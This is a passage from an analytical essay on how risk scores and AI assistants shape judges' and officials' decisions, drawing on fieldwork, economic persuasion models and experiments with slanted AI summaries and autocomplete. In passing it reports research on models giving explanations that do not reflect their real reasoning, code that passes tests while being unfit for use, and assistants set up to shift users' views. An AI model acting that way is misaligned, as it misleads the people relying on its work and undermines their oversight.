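Judges who read the score use it for different purposes. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 judges in four large American courts. One said that he sometimes cited the score to justify a decision that a victim opposed. Another went straight to the score when he had no time to read the file. If both released a low-risk defendant, the court's records would show the same agreement with the tool, even though only the second judge had used the score in place of the evidence.

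### Police who followed a colleague's judgement

Fieldwork in the Dutch police found a different problem, in which the people using a prediction did not know how much of it came from their colleagues. *Hotspots and Blind Spots* (Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2018) draws on 410 hours of observing the use of an algorithm that divided a city into 125-by-125-metre blocks and predicted crime in four-hour periods. Police managers doubted that officers would use its maps without help, so they asked "intelligence officers" to explain them.

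*In the land of the blind, the one-eyed man is king* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022), a later article based on 31 months of fieldwork, describes how the intelligence officers gradually began to steer police action by their own judgement. At first they passed on the algorithm's predictions, then they interpreted them, and eventually they replaced them with their own views. Meanwhile, police officers became more convinced that the algorithm was objective and superior to human judgement. Patrols that believed they were following the algorithm may have been following an intelligence officer.

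Court staff can also resist an algorithm without openly rejecting it. In *Algorithms in practice* (2017), Angèle Christin compared web journalists with legal professionals and found that both used foot-dragging, gaming and open criticism to limit the effect of algorithms on their work.

### What fieldwork can and cannot measure

Court data show that a judge departed from a recommendation, while interviews and observation can show whether she read it, who had altered it and what she was trying to achieve. Interviews and observation work best together, because pretrial hearings are often too short for an observer to work out a judge's reasons, and a judge may describe her habits inaccurately in an interview. One judge told Esthappan that risk scores did not account for high-capacity gun magazines. Months later, when a lawyer cited his client's low score, Esthappan watched her interrupt him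 and order detention because of such a magazine.

But these methods give little idea of how common a practice is. Riley shows that an officer changed entries to test the result, but we cannot tell from an interview how many officers did the same or how many defendants were jailed because of it. Her account of correctional officers comes from pretrial staff, who had reason to blame them for missing interviews. People who break rules may also be less willing to talk to a researcher. Pruss approached 86 judges, and 17% took part. She thinks those who did were probably more interested in risk tools than most, which makes their indifference to this one more convincing.

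Combining fieldwork with administrative data could supply some of the missing numbers. Sarah Riley's dissertation used mixed methods to study how officers' discretion affects risk scores, detention and defendants' later lives, according to her Stanford CCSRE profile.

### A fixed list of inputs

One reply to the objection is that, although many people may influence a risk score, they can do so only through a fixed list of inputs that produces a single bounded output. Suppose a tool calculates its score as S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where each x is an entry, such as 1 for unemployed and 0 for employed, and each w is the number of points that entry carries. Changing one entry from 0 to 1 moves the score by its w. If unemployment carries one point and the cut-off for a higher risk level is 5, an officer's reading of "employed" can change the risk level only for defendants with four points from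 everything else. This also explains why the officer who played with the entries usually saw no change in the recommendation.

A researcher can look for hidden interventions one step at a time. She could ask two officers to score the same interview, then recalculate the result with each set of entries to see whether the recommendation changes. She could also test the local policy separately from the score, as MDRC's *Balancing Promise and Caution in Pretrial Risk Assessments* recommends. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova made a similar comparison in Allegheny County between the mistaken scores and the corrected ones.

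The tribunal judge's assistant has no such list. Its timeline may depend on the documents she uploads, the wording of her request and anything the assistant produced earlier. A researcher who suspects that the missing doctor's letter mattered can put it back and ask other judges to decide the case. But the researcher has to think of the letter first, and the bundle may contain hundreds of other facts that the assistant could have left out or played down. No formula limits how much any of them could affect the judgment. Rerunning the same request may also produce a different timeline from the one the judge saw.

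The reply has limits because the fixed list covers only the calculation. It leaves out the correctional officer's discouraging question, the supervisor's narrative and the cake. A narrative that dwells on a defendant's drug use can steer a judge much as an assistant's summary can, and it is no easier to reduce to points. In some respects an assistant could be easier to study. If the court saved every prompt and draft, researchers would know more about how the timeline was made than they know about most jail conversations. A court could also narrow the gap by fixing the prompts, the documents and the template, although the assistant would still select which facts to include.

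The objection therefore holds. Officials using risk scores were already shaping one another's decisions at several stages, often without leaving a record, so AI assistants did not replace a single override with many small influences. The remaining difference is narrower, in that a researcher can trace those influences further when there is a risk score. She can recalculate the recommendation, then work back to the entries and forward to the judge's order. Even a complete set of an assistant's drafts gives her no standard version against which to measure the judge's departures.

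## Theories of influence over a person who is free to say no

Organisation theorists studied how officials shape one another's decisions long before courts used risk scores. Herbert Simon set out his idea of decision premises in *Administrative Behavior* (1947). In the asylum appeal, the date when the appellant first mentioned torture is a factual premise, and how much a late disclosure should count against him is a value premise. In passages quoted in *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019), Simon wrote that people who work in an organisation get many of their premises from it, both goals and facts.

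Anyone who controls the premises of a decision can therefore influence it without giving an order. Suppose a manager wants fewer appeals to succeed. She could tell her staff to dismiss more of them, but they could refuse. She could instead give them summaries that put every inconsistency in the appellant's account on the first page. They would be just as free to allow each appeal, but they might allow fewer. Researchers can test this with experiments on framing.

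Simon listed five ways in which organisations influence their members: dividing up the work, setting standard practices, passing decisions down the hierarchy, providing channels of communication, and training. The tribunal judge's assistant influences the judge in at least two of these ways. Its template is a standard practice, and its summary is a channel of communication between the evidence and the judge.

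Young, Bullock and Lecy go further in *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance*, defining discretion as carrying out tasks that require nontrivial decisions. This definition attaches discretion to the task instead of the person, so choosing which events belong in a timeline counts as discretion even when software does it. They also describe discretion moving from front-line officials towards the bureaucracies that design and run automated systems. In the tribunal, some of it would move to whoever wrote the prompts and the template.

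Simon wrote that hardly any decision in an organisation is the work of one person, even though one person is finally responsible for it. He would not have thought it strange that a judge relies on premises she did not gather. The more important change with an AI assistant may be that one system now supplies premises that used to come from several people.

In a made-up example, three clerks separately prepare the timeline, the list of issues and the final check for omissions, and each has a 10% chance of missing a doctor's letter in the bundle. If they work independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If one assistant does all three jobs from its own summary, and the summary has a 10% chance of leaving the letter out, the chance is one in ten. The true difference would be smaller because real clerks often work from each other's notes, and it would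 also shrink if the assistant went back to the full bundle for each job.

*Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* criticises Simon for assuming that decisions assembled in this way are generally coherent, and cites Boeing and the US Federal Emergency Management Agency as organisations whose decisions were not. Simon explained where premises come from, but his account does little to help predict when the person at the end of the chain will notice a bad premise.

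### Decisions that have no clear moment

Premises arrive at different times as a decision develops. In *The Structure of "Unstructured" Decision Processes*, Mintzberg, Raisinghani and Théoret (1976) studied 25 decision processes and divided decision-making into three phases. In identification, people recognise that there is a problem and diagnose it. In development, they search for ready-made solutions or design new ones. In selection, they narrow the options, choose one and get it authorised.

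Mintzberg and colleagues complained that researchers had neglected decisions of this kind and concentrated on routine ones, which are easier to describe precisely and to quantify. In their abstract, reproduced in a 2007 post on Value Investing World, they blamed this preference for management science having influenced the lower levels of organisations but hardly the top. Research on human discretion has a similar bias. We know far more about how judges decide bail, where they pick from a short list and the court records their choice, than about how a tribunal judge comes to disbelieve a witness.

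A risk score belongs mostly to the selection phase, because the question and the available answers are already known when it arrives. A general-purpose assistant can take part in all three phases. In the asylum appeal, the list of issues is part of identification, the standard findings and the draft are part of development, and the signature is part of selection. An override, in the usual sense, is also part of selection, so an official who keeps her full freedom in that phase may have lost some of it in the earlier two.

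Managers do not always follow the phases in order. Papadakis (2002) points out in *An Empirical Foundation of Strategic Decision-Making Processes* that they often look for solutions while they are still working out what is wrong, or evaluate their options before they have all the information. Mintzberg and colleagues allowed for this by adding six sets of "dynamic factors" that could interrupt the process or send it back to an earlier phase. An assistant makes it easy to go through the phases out of order, since a caseworker can ask for a finished draft before she has decided what the case is about. If she then reads the file to check the draft, the draft has already influenced what she looks for.

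Mintzberg later doubted whether there was always a decision to find. Mintzberg and Waters (1990), in *Does Decision Get in the Way?*, argued that "decision" is a construct. *Opening up Decision Making* (Langley, Mintzberg and colleagues, 1995) makes the argument most fully. It defines a decision as a commitment to action, then gives examples in which the commitment is very hard to locate. An executive told one researcher, "I frequently don't know when a decision is made in General Motors", because someone usually summed up an emerging position and everyone else nodded. Another car company reportedly hired consultants to find out who inside it had decided to launch a major new model. Langley and colleagues suggest that perhaps nobody had. The car may have resulted from thousands of small choices, such as a designer making a clay model and an engineer working out what it would require.

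Written records can also mislead researchers about when a decision was made. A board's minutes may record a decision to build a factory six months after the owner visited the site and made up her mind. Langley and colleagues also warn that decisions may appear to have tidy phases because of how researchers collect the evidence. If an interviewer asks about a decision stage by stage, people tend to remember it that way.

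One proposal is that people often converge on an action gradually, guided by an increasingly clear image of the result. This describes drafting with an assistant fairly well. An official asks for a version, changes her request, reads another version and eventually has something she is willing to sign. She may never have chosen it over an alternative.

The argument applies less well to courts and public agencies than to car companies. Langley and colleagues acknowledge that a bureaucracy requires an explicit commitment, formally authorised from above, before anyone acts. The law requires the same of judges. A tribunal's decision is dated and signed, so it is clear who made it, and the losing party can appeal. A bail decision made in a hearing of less than five minutes must be close to the most discrete decision that any official makes.

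But a formal decision only fixes when the commitment becomes binding. If the tribunal judge made up her mind when she read the timeline, she has no reason to override the draft a week later, because it agrees with her. A researcher who compares the draft with the signed judgment would find no difference and might conclude that the draft had persuaded her, when in fact the timeline had. The same problem would arise if a clerk rather than an AI had written both documents.

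### A prosecutor who chooses the investigation

Economists can show precisely that a person can decide freely and sensibly on true evidence and still make the choice someone else wants. The standard example comes from Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's 2011 model of persuasion. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) works through it with the following numbers.

A judge must convict or acquit a defendant. She and the prosecutor both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to be right and considers a wrongful conviction as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so she convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He cannot lie or hide results, but he can choose how to investigate, and the judge knows what he chose.

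With no investigation, the judge acquits all 100 defendants because each is probably innocent, and she is right in 70 cases. If the investigation is perfect, she convicts exactly the 30 who are guilty and is right in every case.

The prosecutor can do better for himself with an imperfect investigation. Suppose it always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also points to guilt for a share q of innocent defendants. When the judge sees a result that points to guilt, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the defendant is guilty:

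P(guilty | points to guilt) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q)

The judge convicts as long as this is at least 0.5, which requires 0.7q ≤ 0.3, or q ≤ 3/7. The prosecutor picks the largest value that still works, q = 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, the investigation then points to all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent, so the judge convicts 60 people.

| Investigation | Guilty people convicted | Innocent people convicted | Total convicted | Cases the judge gets right |
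|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Perfect | 30 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| The prosecutor's choice | 30 | 30 | 60 | 70 |

No investigation could produce more than 60 convictions, because the judge convicts only groups in which at least half the people are guilty, and only 30 people are guilty. More generally, if a share p of defendants is guilty and the judge requires a probability of guilt of at least t, where t is greater than p, the prosecutor can obtain convictions in up to p/t of cases. A judge who insisted on 90% certainty would convict 0.3/0.9, or a third of defendants, barely more than the 30% who are guilty. A demanding standard of proof therefore protects the judge quite well, even though the prosecutor controls the evidence.

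The judge in this example follows the evidence and reasons correctly. When the result points to guilt, the defendant is guilty with a probability of exactly 50%, and when it does not, the probability is zero. But she is right no more often than if she had acquitted everyone without looking at the evidence. The investigation contained useful information, but the prosecutor designed it so that only he benefited.

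An override rate would miss this. If we treat the investigation's result as a recommendation, the judge follows it every time, as she would if the investigation were perfect. The override rate is zero either way, but she convicts 30 innocent people with this investigation and would convict none with a perfect one.

The prosecutor's power depends on being able to commit to an investigation and report whatever it finds. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) compares this with "cheap talk", in which he can say anything after learning the truth. The judge then has no reason to believe him, so she ignores him and acquits everyone. *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy* (2025) applies the model to roads shared by automated and human-driven cars, and describes one advantage of the model as being that the person who receives the message knows how the sender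 produces it.

The tribunal judge can see her assistant's timeline but not the rule that decided which events went into it, and there may be no stable rule. She can discount the timeline or read the bundle if she is suspicious, but if she trusts it too much, she could do worse than the judge in the model. Suppose the judge in the model wrongly believed that every investigation was perfect. The prosecutor could then use one that always pointed to guilt, and she would convict all 100 defendants and be right about only 30. The model guarantees that information can never leave the judge worse off than having none, because she understands what she is getting, but real officials don't have that guarantee.

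A rival source of evidence also changes the result. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) includes a version in which a prosecutor and a defence lawyer each choose what evidence to look for. Under certain conditions on what the two sides stand to gain, the truth comes out completely in every equilibrium, meaning every outcome in which neither side would gain by changing its own strategy. This is encouraging for the asylum appeal, where the appellant's lawyer has a strong reason to mention the doctor's letter at the hearing, but less so for a benefits claim that a caseworker decides alone.

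### A proposer who writes the only draft

In a 1978 model by Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal, one person, the agenda setter, makes a proposal, and another can only accept it or leave things as they are. Unlike the persuasion model, it concerns what the second person can choose rather than what she believes, and it applies even if she knows everything.

Suppose an official is reviewing a family's weekly support payment. She thinks £50 would be right. If she does nothing, the payment stays at £20. The person who writes the proposal wants £90. The official's dissatisfaction with a payment of £x is |x − 50|, so she dislikes a payment that is £10 too high as much as one that is £10 too low.

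Doing nothing leaves her £30 from what she wants. She will accept any proposal that leaves her no further away than that:

|x − 50| ≤ 30, which means 20 ≤ x ≤ 80

The proposer therefore asks for £80, and she agrees. She could have refused, nobody deceived her, and she correctly prefers the proposal to anything worse than £20. Yet the payment is £30 more than she would have chosen, and she is no happier than if nothing had happened.

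The worse it is for the official to do nothing, the more power the proposer has. If the payment were already £45, the official would accept no more than £55. If it were zero, she would accept anything up to £100, and the proposer could get the full £90. An official with a backlog and a deadline is close to the second situation, because she can hardly leave the case undecided.

Officials who use AI assistants can usually write their own version, which Romer and Rosenthal's official can't do. The following illustration adds that option to their model. Suppose the official can write her own decision and set the payment at £50, but doing so takes time and effort that bother her as much as a payment that is £10 wrong. Doing nothing still bothers her as much as a payment that is £30 wrong, so she now compares each draft with writing her own. She therefore keeps any draft that sets the payment between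 £40 and £60.

| Cost of writing her own version | Highest draft that survives |
|---|---|
| 0 | £50 |
| 10 | £60 |
| 20 | £70 |
| 30 or more | £80 |

Being able to write her own version protects the official much more than being able to say no, as long as writing it takes little effort. It adds no protection once that effort is as bad for her as leaving the payment unchanged.

The kind of effort matters too. If correcting a draft took only typing, and the typing for each pound of correction took effort worth less than a pound to her, she would correct every draft all the way back to £50. Small errors survive because she has to put in a fixed amount of effort before she can correct anything. The tribunal judge can delete a sentence in seconds, but working out which sentence to delete may mean reading the bundle, which takes as long for a small error as for a large one.

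The override rate is misleading here, as it was in the persuasion example. A proposer who knows the official well will never ask for more than she would accept, so she never rejects a draft. If a clumsier proposer asked for £65, the official would reject the draft and set the payment at £50 herself, which would count as an override. An agency that tracked overrides would therefore find more of them under the clumsier proposer, even though the official got exactly the payment she wanted.

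### Influence without a goal

Both models give the other party a goal. The prosecutor wants convictions and the proposer wants £90, and each adjusts what he does to get as much as possible from the person who decides. An AI assistant need not have such a goal. Researchers who use the persuasion game to study language models have to supply the goal themselves. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), for example, instructs the model playing the judge that the prosecutor's goal is to argue for conviction.

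The models therefore prove that a person can keep her freedom to refuse and still lose much of her influence over the result. They don't show how often this happens or how large the effect is. The 60% and the £80 depend on numbers chosen to make the example clear, and on the assumption that the persuader pushes as far as he can.

An assistant can influence payments without having a goal. Suppose rewriting takes enough effort that an official accepts any draft within £10 of the payment she would have set. If the drafts are always £5 too high because the assistant learned from files in a more generous district, she accepts them all and the average payment rises by £5, although nobody intended it. If the drafts are instead right on average but vary evenly between £40 and £60, the average stays at £50, but two families with identical needs could receive payments £20 apart when she would have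 given both £50. She has lost some control over individual cases, and an agency that looked only at its total spending would miss this.

This example still assumes the official can tell that a draft is £5 too high. If she has no firm figure in mind, she might accept more.

The goal may also be someone else's, not the assistant's. A department that wants to clear a backlog can choose the template, write the standard instructions and decide what the summary includes. It is then in much the same position as the agenda setter, and the assistant only delivers its proposals to the official. A department could already do this with paper forms, but it can rewrite an instruction to an assistant in a minute and apply it to every case the next morning.

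Relins and Birks argue that persuasion is harder to separate from the technology than this suggests, because the fluency that makes language models useful also makes their output hard to resist. They cite a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, with 19 language models and nearly 77,000 participants, in which the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The study shows that well-argued text is poor evidence of accuracy, but it concerned political persuasion and methods that increased it, so it does not show that an assistant summarising a file will sway the reader.

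### When checking means doing the work again

In the payment example, the outcome depends on how much effort it takes the official to find out that a draft is wrong and replace it. Relins and Birks's main argument against relying on human review is, in effect, that this takes a great deal of effort for the work people want assistants to do.

They begin with narrow tools, where they think human review makes sense. An official reviewing a risk score does a different job from the tool. She considers whether the score makes sense given what else she knows, such as something the defendant said in court, rather than checking the arithmetic behind it. She can also consider the tool's past accuracy.

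A general-purpose assistant that summarises or assesses a file does the same job as the official. Relins and Birks argue that to find an error in its analysis, she must already know the correct analysis or work it out herself. The assistant adds nothing if she already knows it, and otherwise a proper check means doing the work it was supposed to save her. Agencies that promise both faster work and meaningful human review are therefore promising two things that compete for the official's time.

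Suppose an official takes 60 minutes to analyse a file, and an AI assistant can produce an analysis almost at once. If fully checking that analysis also takes 60 minutes, she saves no time. If she spends only 15 minutes checking, she saves 45 but properly checks only about a quarter of the analysis. A schedule that assumes she will save 45 minutes on each file therefore limits how much she can check, even before she gets tired of approving one draft after another.

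She cannot get around this by asking the assistant to explain itself. Relins and Birks cite 2023 research by Turpin and colleagues in which language models gave coherent step-by-step reasons that often did not reflect what had determined their answers. Newer models may do better, but an official who reads the explanation still has to find out whether it is true.

The argument is too strong as a general claim, because plenty of work is much easier to check than to produce. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some effort, but confirming that 83 × 97 is correct takes one multiplication. In legal work, finding a useful precedent may take an afternoon, while looking up a citation to see whether the case exists takes a minute. Relins and Birks also move too quickly from the fact that an official *could* do the analysis to the conclusion that the assistant is redundant.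 An experienced judge may recognise a sound summary of the law in five minutes when writing one would have taken her an hour.

The doctor's letter shows where their argument is strongest. Suppose the bundle has 400 pages, and the assistant's timeline has 20 entries, each with a page number. At a minute a page, the judge can check every entry in 20 minutes. To check that nothing important is missing, she has to read the other 380 pages, which takes more than six hours. Page references help her find a false statement quickly, but they don't help her find an omission. The same applies to framing, since every line in a list of issues can be accurate even if the list omits the issue that should have decided the case.

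Even where software can do the checking, it may check the wrong thing. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study by Rein of programming tasks with unit tests, which are small automatic checks that code does what it should. Rein chose these tasks because success was easy to measure, but code that passed the tests was often still unfit for use. That result may be out of date for newer models, but a test covers only what its author thought of, as with the omission check that compares the judge's draft with a faulty summary.

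An agency could also pick one file in ten at random, instead of checking every case in full, and have an official analyse it from scratch and compare the result with the assistant's. The agency would keep most of the saving and learn how often the assistant's work was seriously wrong. Relins and Birks would probably reply that there is no agreed standard for what counts as wrong in open-ended analysis. That is partly true, but two officials could surely agree that missing a letter about torture was a serious error. A bigger problem is that sampling protects claimants on average but does nothing for those whose files were not picked.

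Supervisors have always signed work they did not redo. A senior official who approves a junior colleague's report relies on knowing how careful the colleague is and on judging the conclusion by the quality of the reasoning. Relins and Birks argue that the quality of the reasoning is not a reliable guide with language models, because they write persuasively whether or not they are right. An official might still know how reliable an assistant is if the agency kept good records of its errors on one fixed task. But the records would lose much of their value whenever the supplier changed the model or staff began to use it for something else.

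The argument that human review of general-purpose AI is incoherent can be defended only in part. Proper review uses up time the assistant saved when the official has to look for omissions, judge a framing or weigh a large body of evidence. It uses up much less when she can check the output against a source or a calculation. Most drafts need both kinds of review, and an official who has verified all the citations may easily feel she has checked the whole document.

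Relins and Birks's preprint had not been peer reviewed, and it contains no measurements of how long police officers take to check anything. Its argument is probably more persuasive for policing than for courts. In the asylum appeal, a lawyer who knows about the doctor's letter will be in the room and can do some of the judge's checking for her. When a police supervisor reads an incident summary to decide whether a child is at risk, usually nobody on the other side has seen the summary, and an omission may stay hidden until the child is harmed.

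## Experiments on AI summaries, suggested options and drafts

The persuasion model proves that someone who selects the evidence can steer a judge who decides freely and reasons correctly, but its numbers are invented. Researchers can get real numbers from experiments by randomly giving people different summaries, suggestions or drafts, which they are free to ignore, and comparing what they conclude.

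### Summaries that leave out one side

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested one-sided summaries. They showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page listed 12 results in random order, with four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral. A control group saw only this list. Everyone else also saw a 100-word summary by OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. The summary added no information to the list.

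The tribunal judge's timeline similarly draws on some documents in the bundle and leaves others out. In the experiment, though, the omitted material was on the same page.

The summaries still influenced people. On a six-point scale, attitudes were about 0.38 points more favourable than the control group's after a summary of benefits, and about 0.40 points less favourable after a summary of harms. The two groups therefore ended up nearly 0.8 points apart, although both had the same 12 results in front of them.

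The effects on people's intentions and policy support were less consistent. Summaries of harms shifted both by about a third of a point, while summaries of benefits had no statistically detectable effect on either. But the difference between the two kinds of summary was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that summaries of harms persuade people more than summaries of benefits do.

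Xu and colleagues also compared summaries at the top of the page with summaries in the middle. Summaries at the top affected attitudes more, most clearly when they described harms, where the difference was about a quarter of a point. Placement did not detectably affect intentions or policy support.

We can't easily tell whether people noticed the slant. They trusted summaries of benefits and summaries of harms about equally, but nobody saw a balanced summary, so we don't know whether they would have trusted one more. They also couldn't click on the results, and half finished the study in under five minutes. Readers with more time and a reason to care might have relied on the summary less.

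Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, looked more closely at whether it matters if people read an AI summary before or after customer reviews, and at whether people knew what had influenced them. They asked 278 people to imagine buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. For each product, participants read the seller's description, then either an AI summary of customer reviews followed by four reviews, or the reviews followed by the summary. Participants rated the product on a five-point scale after each step. The researchers used real summaries from Amazon but reversed the judgements by hand to create a positive and a negative version of each.

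Wang and colleagues measure the influence of a summary or a set of reviews as

influence = (rating after − rating before) × v

where v is +1 if the material is positive and −1 if it is negative. A positive result means that the rating moved in the direction of the material. On average, the AI summaries moved attitudes by 0.64 points. Their statistical model implies the following effects for someone with an average rating beforehand:

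| AI summary | Shown before the reviews | Shown after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 1.5 points | 0.6 points |
| Positive | 0.3 points | 0.2 points |

Positive summaries probably had less effect because the seller's description had already made a good impression. Negative summaries had a large effect when they came first, but a much smaller one when participants had already read the reviews.

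The reviews were about equally influential whether they came first or second. When they conflicted with the AI summary, more than three-quarters of attitude ratings changed after people read the reviews, compared with just over half after they read the summary. This contradicted the researchers' prediction that people would side with the AI. Reading the original material could therefore correct a misleading first impression, but only if people read it. Wang and colleagues cite 2025 research by the Pew Research Center in which Google users were less likely to click on links when the page included an AI summary.

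Participants may also have underestimated how much the summaries influenced them. They ranked the AI summary as more helpful than the reviews in about 16% of cases, but it moved their ratings more than the reviews did in 27 to 28%. Their rankings matched the more influential source about two-thirds of the time. This evidence is only suggestive, because Wang and colleagues had not planned the comparison in advance and a source can be helpful without changing anyone's mind.

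On this evidence, the tribunal judge would be better protected if she read the bundle before the timeline, but she would then lose most of the time the timeline was meant to save. Participants, by contrast, lost almost no time by checking the summary against the four product reviews, which take a minute or two to read.

### Whether suggestions narrow the options

An assistant could narrow people's options by making different people write more alike or by making one person consider fewer possibilities. The first can happen without the second. If everyone used to think of a different pair of options and now thinks of the same four, the group's options are less varied even though each person considers more.

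There is some evidence that AI suggestions make people's writing more alike. Two abstracts listed beside *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* in the US National Science Foundation's online repository describe experiments on this. In one, 200 people wrote introductions to themselves with an assistant that favoured one of three topics: interests, work or hospitality. The researchers concluded that such assistants may change which topics people write about. In the other, 118 people from India and the United States did writing tasks with or without AI suggestions. The suggestions led Indian participants to adopt Western writing styles and saved them less time than they saved American participants. *Who Accommodates Whom?*, a paper about conversations between people and AI, also cites evidence that writing with language models makes content less diverse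 across users.

These experiments measured what people wrote, which may differ from what they considered. Someone might think of five topics and accept the suggested one because it saves typing.

*ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (Ma, Jazmati and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring the range of a person's analysis. Its 800 participants prepared to negotiate for a fictional aid organisation that wanted to deliver food to a refugee camp. A local militia member controlled access to the camp. Participants had 15 minutes to work through 15 documents, nearly 7,000 words in total, and then answered written questions about each side's aims, where the sides agreed, and what deal might work.

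The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four versions of the software:

- **Documents only** gave them the case files and a space for notes.
- **Chat** added a general-purpose assistant that had access to all the files.
- **Completed analysis** added a sheet that the AI had already filled in, following a framework that professional negotiators use.
- **Step-by-step analysis** used the same framework but started with an empty sheet. The AI filled it in as the participant asked questions, and participants could accept or reject later changes.

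Two experienced negotiators listed items that a good answer could include, and an AI system scored the answers against these lists. The researchers had checked its scoring against the negotiators' own. Coverage, the average share of listed items that people mentioned, was 3.7 percentage points higher with any form of AI than with documents only. It was 2.4 percentage points higher with the two versions that had a framework than with chat. It was also 3.2 percentage points higher with the step-by-step version than with the completed analysis, but this difference could have been due to chance.

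This seems to be evidence against narrowing. People with AI covered more of the other side's aims, the common ground and the issues that a deal had to settle. They were not detectably better or worse at identifying what could go wrong with the deal they proposed. Ma and colleagues connect this null result to the design of the framework, which improved the parts of the work it represented. They also cite earlier research showing that people attend to the considerations a decision aid includes and overlook those it leaves out. But their result doesn't show that the framework made people overlook risks, because the step-by-step sheet could record risks that came up in conversation, and people with AI did no worse on risks than people without it.

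The higher scores aren't conclusive either. Participants could consult their notes, chats and AI-generated sheets while answering, so some may have copied points they had never thought about. Also, only 45% to 55% of the people assigned to each version completed the study, and the rate differed between versions. If people who found the more complicated software difficult were more likely to leave, the scores of those who stayed would make it look better than it was.

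Participants' sense of control was almost identical in all four groups, at just over 5 on a seven-point scale. Their sense that the work was their own fell when they had AI, and fell further when the AI worked within a framework. A person can therefore feel in charge of the process while feeling less like the author of the result. An agency that asked staff only whether they felt in control could miss this change.

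### Drafts that people reject

A person who rejects a suggested sentence has overridden the assistant. If her opinion still moves towards the suggestion, counting overrides will understate the assistant's influence.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested writing assistants in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Across two experiments, 2,582 people wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal or felons should be allowed to vote. Some wrote alone, while others used an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. If a participant typed "In my view", the assistant might complete the sentence with an argument against the death penalty. Participants then gave their own opinion in a survey.

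According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw slanted autocomplete suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale. About three-quarters of those who had AI help called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues also showed people the AI's suggestions as ordinary text, which had a weaker effect than writing with the assistant. They conclude that part of the influence came from people putting the AI's views into their own writing. This would help explain why a draft can be more persuasive than a memo that makes the same points.

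Science News reports that opinions also shifted among people who accepted none of the suggestions, and Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reports that they moved towards the AI's position. Neither gives a separate figure for this group, so its shift may have been smaller than half a point.

These people selected themselves by rejecting the suggestions, and those who disagreed with the AI presumably had more reason to do so. That should have left the group further from the AI's position than average and made a shift towards it harder to find. The result would be more secure if the researchers had compared people who held similar opinions before they began to write.

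If the press accounts are right, rejecting a suggestion does not cancel its influence. A log of these participants' choices would show an override rate of 100%, yet their opinions moved. In the asylum appeal, the judge might delete a draft paragraph that calls the appellant evasive and still think him a little less credible because she read it. The experiment shows why deleted text is poor evidence that a draft had no effect, but it doesn't prove that the judge would be influenced, because she has heard evidence and must give reasons, while the participants were giving opinions on familiar controversies.

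An earlier experiment found a similar shift. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, describes how Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those given an AI assistant slanted toward one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant as those who wrote without AI. They were also significantly more likely to say they held that opinion.

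Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that warning people about the assistant's bias, before or after the writing task, did not reduce its effect. That result may depend on how people use the AI. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which people discussed a mistaken belief about economics with ChatGPT, which argued for the view most economists hold. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. People may be more guarded when a chatbot argues with them than when an assistant finishes their sentences, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

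### Permission to use AI in peer review

Most of these participants had little reason to care whether they reached a good answer. Reviewers for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had much more reason to care, because they were researchers assessing one another's papers and their recommendations helped decide which papers the conference accepted.

In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) worked with the organisers of the 2026 conference to compare two policies. The conservative policy banned reviewers from using language models. The permissive policy let them use a model to understand a paper and related research, and to polish reviews they had written, but not to judge the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses or draft the review.

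In the first part of the trial, Kim and colleagues took the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy and randomly moved 1,686 of them to the conservative policy. In the second, they randomly assigned reviewers who had no preference, 1,008 to the conservative policy and 912 to the permissive one. They then compared reviews from the two groups on the 940 papers that had at least one review from each.

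The policies made almost no difference to decisions:

| Outcome | Papers moved to the conservative policy | Papers left under the permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score, from 1 to 6 | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average reviewer confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.57 | 3.55 |

Reviews were about 7% longer under the permissive policy. The senior researchers who oversaw the process rated them slightly higher, but this advantage halved once Kim and colleagues adjusted for length. A comparison of reviewers of the same paper found no detectable difference in quality. The average difference in scores was 0.002 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.067 to 0.071.

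These are strong null results about the policies, but they measure the effect of permission to use AI, not of using it. In an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of reviewers under the conservative policy said they had used a language model anyway, and 8.5% under the permissive policy said they had not used one. Over a third of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one forbidden use.

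A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose permission affects scores only by making some reviewers use AI who otherwise would not. The average effect of AI use on those reviewers' scores is then

effect of use = effect of permission / increase in the share of reviewers who use AI

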